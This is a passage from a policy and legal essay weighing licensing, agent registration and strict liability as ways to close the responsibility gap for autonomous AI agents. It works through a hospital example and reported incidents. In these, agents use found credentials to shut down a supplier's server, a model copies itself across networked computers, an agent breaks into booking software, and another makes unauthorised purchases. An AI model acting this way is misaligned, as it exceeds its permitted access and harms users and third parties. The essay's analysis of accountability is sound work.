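The SAE levels describe what a car does but don't make anyone responsible for it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorize a car to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. That company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The authorization specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself.

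While the car is driving itself, the law protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. She is still responsible for other things, such as making sure children wear seat belts. Her protection ends if the car signals her to take over and gives her enough time to do so.

Under the act, if a self-driving car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the manufacturer or software developer, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. The company is not convicted of the driving offence, but it commits a crime if it does something wrong itself, such as hiding safety information from the regulator. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, is therefore a little misleading when it says that the act makes the company directly liable for driving offences.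 Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

This arrangement largely avoids Sparrow's objection to punishing officers for events they could not control. Nobody goes to prison for the car's decisions, but the company that applied for the role has to explain what happened and put it right.

The main test in Britain's 2024 act has a single threshold, although Interface also describes the British approach as based on levels of autonomy. A car passes if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching in order to intervene. A law on AI agents might not need five levels either.

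The act limits autonomy by barring cars from driving themselves without authorization. It also gives victims a company to hold responsible, which they might otherwise have lacked. A licence can therefore close the responsibility gap while leaving a machine considerable autonomy, which counts against step 3 of the argument for a cap.

Interface warned in April 2025 that there was little evidence about how well the act would work, because it was new and self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

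### From drivers to deployers

Interface would divide AI agents into five levels by the breadth of their tasks, what they can access, and whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act. As the user's control decreases, more of the liability would shift to the developer. This shift starts at level 3 in the brief's summary, but the main discussion leaves the user in charge until level 4. Interface expects the shift to encourage developers to build in approval steps and other controls, because these would lower the legal standard of care they must meet.

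A user with no liability might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly, so Interface would leave some responsibility with both the developer and the user. Someone sitting in a self-driving car has little influence over what it does, but the hospital chose which systems its agent could reach, how long it ran and whether anyone read its log. That makes the hospital more like a company that runs driverless taxis. The UK act provides for a separate licence for such companies, and a law on agents could similarly give the developer and the deployer separate duties.

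Standards are also harder to set for agents than for cars. Under the UK act, the aim is for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and most people roughly know what that means. There is no equivalent for an agent that does tasks as different as closing accounts and negotiating a contract. Interface acknowledges that driving is narrower than the work many agents do, so a licence for an agent would probably have to cover a specific job.

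Four more clauses would add a licence to the hospital's rule.

12. Nobody may deploy an agent that can take consequential actions unless a company holds a licence for it.
13. The licence must specify where the agent may work, what it may do alone and when it must ask.
14. If the agent does harm, the licensed company must investigate, explain what happened and correct the cause. The deployer has the same duty if it used the agent outside the conditions of the licence.
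15. The regulator may fine a company that fails in these duties, and may suspend or withdraw the licence.

Suppose the licence required the agent to ask before using credentials it had found, but the agent logged in to the supplier's server without asking. The developer would owe the patients an explanation even if it had tested the agent carefully. If the hospital had switched off the approval step to save time, it would also have to explain itself. These clauses make someone answerable, but they don't specify who should compensate the patients when everyone took reasonable care.

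### Registering agents to a person or company

A licensing system would need a record of who is responsible for each agent. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register for agents modelled on company registration, with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records more about the agent and offers legal protections in return.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed procedure for disputes.

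According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the standard tier would record the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and its level of autonomy. Werbach hopes that the legal protections and a new insurance market would persuade people to register without a government mandate.

One of those protections is limited liability, which shields the deployer from some of the victims' claims. That makes it an awkward incentive if the purpose is to give victims someone to hold responsible. Werbach would let courts remove the protection in some cases, as they occasionally do when owners abuse a company.

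Blycha and colleagues propose that every agent that takes consequential actions be registered to an identified person or company, preferably when the agent is created. They compare this with the registration of companies, vehicles and ships. Software would also check each action against the agent's recorded authority before the agent carried it out. The EU already requires providers to register high-risk AI systems, but this requirement probably misses most agents, according to Blycha and colleagues, and would probably miss the hospital's.

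Registration alone would not close the responsibility gap. AI Frontiers describes an identifier that would link an agent to a responsible person, much as a licence plate does for a car, without revealing that person's identity in every transaction. But a licence plate only helps an injured pedestrian find the car's owner, who may not be liable. The hospital's patients already know whose agent shut down the server. Identifiers would be more useful in cases like the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had announced it. Even then, agents breaking into a system might not identify themselves.

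It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. For a test as large as OpenAI's, it would be simpler to register the whole operation and make one company responsible for every agent it starts, including any copies those agents make.

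Some copies may spread without anyone's permission. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a publicly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. Their system would let organisations refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer.

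### Many settings and frequent updates

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how someone uses it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or a different setting can greatly change what an agent does, even if the underlying model stays the same. The model that managed the hospital's servers might also catalogue the archive's cards, so a single licence for the model would be too strict for the archive or too lax for the hospital.

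Licences for particular uses would solve this problem but create much more work for the regulator. If 3,000 hospitals buy the agent, a regulator can't examine every network. It could instead license the agent for a type of setting, such as hospital IT with no access to clinical systems, and have each hospital confirm that it meets the conditions. Some hospitals would be mistaken. The hospital in the example might have said in good faith that its agent had no access to other companies' systems, because nobody remembered the password in the configuration file.

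Frequent updates are a more serious problem. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) warns that a self-updating medical system may behave very differently within months of being cleared. If a developer updates its agent every week and each review takes 90 days, the developer will release about 12 more versions before the regulator finishes reviewing the first.

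The regulator could approve the process for making changes instead of each change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for some medical devices. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and it needs no further approval if it keeps to the plan. The developer of the hospital's agent could repeat the test with the planted password for each new version, and return to the regulator only if the agent fails the test or the update gives it new powers.

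This helps less with agents that edit their own memory or instructions, because their behaviour can change without a new version. Deployers would have to keep testing those agents while using them.

Licensing also tends to favour large firms because much of the cost is fixed. If certification costs $200,000, a firm with 20 customers has to recover $10,000 from each, while a firm with 20,000 customers has to recover $10. Interface reports a similar concern that stricter liability would deter smaller firms, though it says the evidence is limited. A regulator could reduce the disadvantage, but probably not eliminate it, by exempting agents that only give advice or work in isolation and by letting small firms build on agents that already have a licence.

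### Should an agent have a doctor's licence?

Some medical researchers want to license AI much as we license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Eric Bressman made this argument in 2025. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since supported the approach, particularly for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision.

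In September 2026 the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published a new version of a model law for US states. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the law would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe using AI, without human supervision of individual cases. A new company would get a two-year provisional licence and could move to a full one if its service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state made no decision within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, but neither state passed them.

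The Cicero proposal would create a responsible party, because a patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship, as she would with a doctor. But it would limit autonomy poorly, because a fully autonomous system could receive a license merely because the regulator had fallen behind with its work.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the FDA, rejected the comparison with clinicians in *JAMA Health Forum* the same month. According to Nonalgorithmic, he regards an agent as "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician. He emphasizes independent checks of sellers' claims and control over the conditions of use. For example, patients may come to trust an agent that adjusts their blood pressure medication if their own doctor recommends it, but the same agent may be riskier if anyone can use it without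 a doctor. The American Medical Association also opposes giving AI a physician's licence in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

Sharfstein's point about scale is strong. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and makes a serious mistake with 1% of them harms one patient every five days on average. An agent with the same error rate and 100,000 patients a day would harm 1,000 of them daily. Medical licensing also relies on doctors to recognize the limits of their competence and to fear losing their careers. An agent may be poor at recognizing its limits and has no career to lose, although the company that sells it could lose its business.

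This is a good objection to certifying an agent as generally fit to practise medicine, but a much weaker one to a licence that names a responsible company and restricts how people may use the agent. Such a licence would control the conditions of use, as Sharfstein wants. He warns that a counselling agent may help people who use it in moderation but harm someone who uses it more than 12 hours a day. A licence could set a daily limit and require the company to have a clinician contact anyone who reaches it.

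## Would strict liability close the gap without limits on autonomy?

The licence clauses in the hospital's rule require a company to explain what its agent did and correct the cause. But if everyone took reasonable care, nobody has to pay the patients. Strict liability would make someone pay even then, and its supporters can argue that the law would therefore have no need to limit autonomy. If they are right, step 3 of the argument for a cap is false, because a less restrictive measure would close the gap.

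### Paying without a culprit

Under strict liability, a patient would have to prove that the agent shut down the server and that the shutdown injured her, but not that anyone should have foreseen it. A company would owe her damages even if the manager and the developer both had excellent excuses.

Strict liability seems fairer than searching for a culprit. Sparrow objected to punishing an officer for something outside the officer's control, but a company that pays damages is not being judged guilty. It also kept the money that the agent saved, and the damages are an ordinary cost of running agents.

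Strict liability also avoids most of the drafting problems with caps. No court would have to count an agent's steps or decide whether it was at L4 or L5. Splitting the two-week job into fourteen one-day jobs would not reduce the damages the hospital owed. A legislature could let the people who know the work decide how long an agent runs and what it can access. The archive could let its agent run all week, since the agent is unlikely to hurt anyone. The hospital would have to think harder about what its agent could access.

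### How carefully, and how much

Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the harm an activity causes depends on both how carefully people do it and how much they do it. Negligence law mostly controls care. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or looking at her phone, but hardly ever whether her trip was worth making. A driver who always takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents she still causes, so she has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how often to drive. Under strict liability she pays for those accidents too, which gives her a reason to skip trips that are worth less to her than the harm they risk, as well as to drive carefully.

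Suppose a hospital group can run up to three AI agents. Even with every reasonable precaution, each causes an average of $50,000 of harm a year to other people. The first agent saves the group $120,000 a year, the second another $70,000 and the third another $30,000. Under negligence, a careful group pays for none of the harm, so it runs all three. A patient would struggle to win a negligence case by arguing that the group ran too many agents if it ran each one carefully. Under strict liability, the group stops at two, because the third would save it $30,000 and cost it $50,000 in damages. Two agents produce a net gain of $90,000 a year ($190,000 in savings minus $100,000 in harm), while three produce a net gain of only $70,000.

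Victims can also affect the risk, and strict liability can make them less careful. A supplier that knows the hospital will pay for any intrusion has less reason to cancel old passwords. Courts can respond by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims. Strict liability works best where victims can do little to protect themselves, as is true of patients on a ward.

### The price of leaving an agent unattended

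A firm also chooses how much autonomy to give each agent. Suppose it can save $30,000 a year by running an agent unattended instead of keeping a human in charge. This creates a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $50 million, and the human would have prevented it. The expected loss is

0.001 × $50,000,000 = $50,000 a year.

| Rule | Saving | Expected damages | Firm's expected gain from running the agent unattended |
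|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court finds the firm careful | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability | $30,000 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

If running an agent unattended would cost other people more than it saves the firm, a solvent firm that must pay for any accident will keep a human in charge, but a careful firm that pays only for negligence will still run the agent unattended.

Under negligence, the result depends on what the court counts as careful. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. In the example, the human would cost $30,000 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm, so by Hand's test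 the firm was careless to leave the agent alone.

Negligence could in principle lead to the same decision as strict liability, but the patients would have to prove something like the 0.1% figure. If every other hospital runs the same agent unattended, a jury may also well think it reasonable to do so. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove the figure in court. The firm makes its own estimate and pays if that estimate is too low.

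Strict liability also lets firms give agents more autonomy as they improve, without waiting for legislators to amend a statute. With these numbers, the firm breaks even on running the agent unattended when the chance of an accident is 0.06% a year. If a new version reduces the chance to 0.02%, expected damages fall to $10,000 and the firm can run it unattended. The firm can also choose partial supervision. If a daily review costs $10,000 a year and cuts the original risk to 0.02%, the firm comes out $10,000 ahead of keeping a human in charge all the time.

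All of this depends on the firm's estimate of the risk, and a one-in-a-thousand risk is hard to measure. A firm that guesses 0.05% when the true risk is 0.1% expects to pay $25,000 a year, so it runs the agent unattended. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to estimate the risk honestly but doesn't make the risk easier to measure.

### Explosives, cattle and employees

Courts created much of strict liability without legislation, and in principle they could extend it to AI agents. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced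 AI systems as abnormally dangerous.

Using AI agents could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, and so bring strict liability, for a laboratory that tests how well its most capable models can attack software, but not for a hospital's IT department, because managing file storage rarely injures anyone. Agents may also soon be too common to qualify. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using them for more and more work. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a US appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Developers would argue that ordinary care could also have prevented most accidents with agents.

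The law on animals fits better in one respect. Owners of cattle are traditionally strictly liable when the herd wanders onto a neighbour's land and does damage, and an agent that strays onto a supplier's server looks rather similar. The keeper of a normally harmless animal is also strictly liable once he knows that particular animal is dangerous. After the summer of 2026, developers could hardly deny knowing that their agents sometimes break into other people's computers. But these rules developed for livestock and physical injuries, and most judges would probably be reluctant to apply them to software.

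A more modest step would be to extend the employer's liability to AI agents. A court could make the hospital pay if the agent's conduct would have been negligent from an employee. A technician who shut down an unfamiliar server because it added to the bill would clearly have been careless. The patients would get back the claim they lost when the agent replaced the technician, and the hospital wouldn't have to pay for every accident. But courts would first have to stop treating a computer program as merely its user's instrument.

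Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo says plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Negligence may be easier to prove than it sounds. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

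Still, an inference of fault does not help the patients if the hospital and the developer can prove they were careful. In the United States, strict liability for AI agents in general would probably require legislation.

### Europe's new directive and the one it dropped

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that it was careful. But the victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

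The directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect once the victim shows that one is likely. The manufacturer can usually still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

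If the hospital were in Europe, its patients would have a good case against the developer, because people are surely entitled to expect that an agent won't use a password nobody gave it to switch off another company's server. The supplier would have no claim, because the directive compensates only human beings. The hospital would owe nothing under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent. A smaller gap would remain because the directive requires a defect. If an agent that was as safe as people are entitled to expect made a rare mistake, no one would have to pay.

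European lawmakers have considered closing the rest of the gap. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which kept the requirement of fault but would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. The directive wouldn't have helped the patients in the original hospital case, because nobody was at fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

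### Four American proposals

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarizes it section by section. A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main terms. Representative Lori Trahan then released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a fourth proposal, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology.

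| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Harm to consumers or businesses from an AI system | A defective design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer and the operator | Hacking by an AI agent | For the developer, a lack of reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known the agent could hack. For the operator, knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage |
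| CLAIM Act (draft) | The developer | Harm from AI agents | The harm and its cause, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm | The harm and its cause, with no need to prove a defect |

The AI LEAD Act is a product liability bill, but much of it still depends on something like fault. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a provision that makes developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says a victim could rely on a reasonable alternative design or show that the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. A court could also infer a defect, without identifying it, from the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes. The hospital's patients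 might succeed on that basis.

Some American courts are moving in the same direction without the bill. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. But the bill would probably go further than existing product law, because its definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own use. It could therefore cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had never released. The committee's summary lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general among those who could sue, so Hugging Face might need an attorney general to take up its case.

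The Hawley-Murphy bill is the closest of the four to ordinary fault. Under it, nobody would pay in the original hospital case, where the developer had reasonable safeguards and the manager knew nothing of the danger. Its main effect would be on criminal law, where the gap is widest. The current hacking statute requires intent, but the bill would let prosecutors convict a developer that should have known what its agent could do and failed to restrain it. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they could. A case like that one would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

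Trahan's draft would do the most for the hospital's patients. As Stanciuc describes it, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which negligence law does not do.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is just as strict but much narrower. It covers only catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. As in California, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

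The $50 million accident in the worked example would probably fall far below these thresholds, so the bill wouldn't change the firm's decision. But the bill would also add up harm over any 12-month period. If thousands of hospitals ran the same agent and it killed a total of 100 patients in a year, the developer could owe damages for every death. If it killed fewer than 100, the families would have to rely on existing law.

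Paul Ohm's suggestion to the Senate would avoid that sudden jump. He would hold both developers and deployers strictly liable for any serious injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

### The White House's preference for liability

In autumn 2026, according to Eastland, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks joined Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in arguing that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

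This is support for liability in general rather than strict liability. Existing laws mostly require carelessness, a defect or intent. Bessent's remark that creators should be liable for what they build sounds strict, but the administration's own framework for legislation would limit liability. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* dates the framework to 20 March 2026. In it, according to The Fulcrum, the administration opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Roll Call reports that Hawley's call for new legislation put him at odds with the White House.

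An opponent of caps therefore can't point to the administration's policy as proof that liability will do the job instead.

### The worry about innovation

Reason, a libertarian magazine, says Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. An economist could say more precisely that, under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its agent does but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the unattended agent in the worked example also gets test results to patients sooner, which is worth $40,000 a year to them. The total benefit is then $70,000, more than the expected harm of $50,000. But the firm receives only $30,000 of that benefit, so it keeps the human in charge and the patients wait longer.

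A stricter rule for machines than for people can also make patients less safe. Suppose human technicians would cause $80,000 of harm a year and the agent would cause $50,000. If the hospital is liable for technicians' accidents only when they are careless, and only a quarter of the harm they cause involves carelessness, it pays $20,000 for their accidents and $50,000 for the agent's. It will keep the technicians unless the agent saves it more than $30,000 a year in other costs. The law could correct this by making the hospital pay for all such accidents, whether a technician or the agent caused them.

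Liability has discouraged useful products before. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small firm that made jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. A company that publishes an AI model for others to build on resembles DuPont in that it supplies one component and may be the only party with enough money to be worth suing.

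But DuPont left the market because of the cost and uncertainty of the lawsuits, even though courts generally didn't hold it liable. Uncertain fault-based law can drive AI companies out of a market too, and they might find it easier to plan around a clear strict liability rule with a predictable insurance premium.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. One gives companies immunity if they adopt safeguards, and the other compensates victims without proof of fault. Immunity would reopen the gap for anyone injured by an agent that had the required safeguards. Someone would also have to list those safeguards, and the list might well include limits on autonomy. A compensation fund would pay victims, but if every firm contributed the same amount, none would save money by keeping a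 human in charge.

Opponents of strict liability should also say who will bear the losses from accidents if companies don't. Without another source of compensation, patients will. A cap on autonomy could be worse for innovation than strict liability, since it prevents a firm from running a forbidden agent even if the firm is willing to pay for all the harm the agent causes.

### Developer or deployer

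In the worked example, the deployer decides whether to keep a human in charge. If only the developer is liable, as Trahan's draft and the Future of Life Institute's bill propose, the deployer saves $30,000 by running the agent unattended and pays no damages if the agent causes harm. The developer could correct this by charging $50,000 a year extra for unattended use. But if it can't tell how each customer uses the agent, it has to raise the price for everyone, and a hospital that keeps a human in charge pays as much as one that doesn't. A developer can usually see whether anyone is approving its agents' actions if it runs them on its own servers, but not if it publishes its model for others to run.

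Developers should nevertheless bear much of the cost, because they control things that deployers can't change. In a summary of a separate model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that the developers of the most powerful models have exclusive control over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. It says these developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. A fix by the developer also protects every customer. For these reasons, the institute's bill on catastrophic harm exempts deployers and voids contracts that make others cover a developer's losses.

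The exemption seems too broad for a hospital group with its own IT department, which chose what its agent could access and how long it could run unsupervised. It makes more sense for consumers. Axios describes an Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent he asked for help allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. The user had no realistic way to test the agent beforehand, so making him pay for the intrusion would do little to prevent the next one. Lior similarly argues that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

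The AI LEAD Act holds the developer liable first and the deployer as a backup. If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later. This protects patients when a developer has disappeared. But if the developer is available and solvent, the court must dismiss a deployer that has neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. Running an agent unattended for two weeks is not obviously misuse, so the hospital might pay nothing under the act for that decision, even though it mattered most.

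German traffic law first holds the keeper of a car, as the party closest to the accident, strictly liable for most injuries the car causes. The keeper must carry insurance and may have a claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective. An injured pedestrian can get compensation without finding out whether the brakes or the driver failed. The hospital's patients are in the same position, since they know whose agent it was but not why it acted as it did.

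Three more clauses would give the patients a similar claim.

16. A business that deploys an agent must compensate anyone whom the agent injures, or whose property, data or computer systems it damages, even if everyone took reasonable care.
17. The company that holds the agent's licence is liable to the victim on the same terms. The victim may recover the whole loss from either company, but only once.
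18. The two companies must divide the cost according to how much their decisions contributed to the harm. No contract between them may reduce what the victim can claim.

The patients could sue the hospital group without proving anything about how the agent worked, and the supplier could recover the cost of restoring its server. The developer would probably bear most of the cost if the agent had used the credentials without asking, against a condition of its licence, but the hospital would bear most of it if it had switched off the approval step. As long as the companies could pay and money could make up for the harm, the hospital would have a good reason to work out for itself which actions needed a human's approval.

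## Where does strict liability fall short?

Strict liability gives a company a reason to restrain its agents only if the company expects to pay for the harm they do. Defenders of a cap on autonomy reply that many companies couldn't pay or would never face a lawsuit, and that money doesn't adequately compensate for some kinds of harm.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that help decide whether to make people pay for accidents afterwards or regulate their behavior beforehand. They are how much the regulator and the private parties know about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

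### Knowledge of the risk

A hospital's managers know far more than a regulator about which of their systems can safely go down for an hour. That favours liability, which leaves such decisions to them.

They know much less about rare accidents. The firm in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance each year of a $50 million accident if it left its agent unattended. A hospital with that risk would expect one accident in 1,000 years, so it would learn almost nothing from five years without one. But 3,000 hospitals running the same agent would have about three accidents a year in total, and a regulator that received a report of each could soon estimate the risk better than any single hospital. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests a federal programme to collect such reports.

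Nobody has much data on a disaster that has never happened. Under strict liability alone, the firms that go ahead with an agent will tend to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A regulator can instead forbid the agent until there is better evidence.

### A firm with $10 million

In the earlier example, the firm saves $30,000 a year by running its agent unattended, and other people lose an expected $50,000. If the firm has only $10 million in assets, it can't pay more than that, however much harm the agent does. Its expected payment under strict liability is

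0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000 a year.

The firm therefore gains $20,000 a year by leaving the agent alone, although society as a whole loses $20,000. If the accident happens, the victims recover only 20 cents for each dollar of harm.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment | Firm's expected gain from running the agent unattended |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | $50,000 | −$20,000 |
| $30 million | $30,000 | $0 |
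| $10 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |

A firm that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so it has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets could buy an extra backup that would reduce the loss in an accident from $50 million to $20 million. The backup would save other people an expected $30,000 a year, but the firm has no financial reason to buy it because an accident would cost the firm its $10 million either way.

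Shavell also found that this problem can be worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a firm with $11 million can pay $10,000 a year for a daily review that cuts the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.02%. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $11,000 in damages without the review, or $12,200 with it ($10,000 for the review and $2,200 in expected damages), so it skips the review. Under negligence, if a court would accept the review as reasonable care, doing it costs the firm only $10,000, so the firm has a reason to do it. However, only strict liability gives victims anything when a careful firm has an accident.

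### Claims that nobody brings

Suppose victims successfully sue after only one accident in four, perhaps because the others never learn whose agent did the damage. Even a rich firm then expects to pay $12,500 a year instead of $50,000, so it runs its agent unattended. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the standard correction, which is to multiply damages by four when a suit succeeds. A $200 million award would restore the right incentive for a firm that could pay it, but wouldn't change the incentive of a firm that couldn't pay even $50 million.

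Small losses are another problem, because people don't sue when the harm is less than the cost of suing. In February 2025, according to ARI, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. If an agent did the same to a million customers, they would lose about $31 million. A class action can combine their claims, and a state attorney general can sue on their behalf, but requiring the agent to get approval before it spends money would protect them without a lawsuit.

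A victim who does sue may lose because of their own mistake. ARI points out that in four US states and the District of Columbia, a negligence claimant who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing, so a supplier that forgot to cancel an old password might lose its claim. A strict liability statute would have to specify whether such rules still apply.

### The cost of each system

Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is harmed, while a regulator must spend money examining agents that will never harm anyone. Liability is clearly cheaper than regulation for the archive's catalogue agent.

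The comparison is closer for hospitals. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through the liability system brings a dollar or more in administrative costs, including lawyers' fees and the parties' time. If the 3,000 hospitals had three accidents a year in total and paid $50 million for each, administrative costs would be at least $150 million, or $50,000 per hospital, enough for a fairly thorough annual inspection. Large claims probably have lower administrative costs per dollar than average, though, and under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide who was careful.

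Applying the four factors leads to different answers for different agents. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as much as it should, because firms may escape paying and regulators know too little. Using both is generally better. But regulation need not mean a cap on autonomy, and there are other ways to deal with firms that can't pay.

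### Insurance, bonds and taxes

The most obvious remedy is to make the firm buy insurance. It probably wouldn't buy it voluntarily, because a fair premium for $50 million of cover is $50,000 a year, and $40,000 of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law requires the cover, and the insurer charges $50,000 for an unattended agent and nothing for a supervised one, the firm keeps a human in charge even though it has only $10 million.

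This depends on the insurer knowing whether anyone is supervising the agent. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm saves $30,000 by removing the human. The firm may then be even less careful than it was without insurance, when it had $10 million to lose. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

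Agents are easier to observe than many insured activities because their logs record who approved what. But an insurer can't tell from a log whether the approver understood the request. It would learn more from the tests with planted requests that the hospital's rule already requires.

Insurance for AI agents is hard to price. ARI notes that insurers lack data on agents, whose accidents vary much more from one setting to another than car crashes do. An update to an agent can also make past claims a poor guide to future ones.

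A legislature could require every deployer to have $50 million in assets. That would exclude a small clinic that could easily pay $50,000 a year for the risk it creates. A cash bond, which the firm deposits in advance, has the same drawback. With a surety bond, another company guarantees the payment, and that company has a reason to check the firm first because it may not be able to recover the money from the firm.

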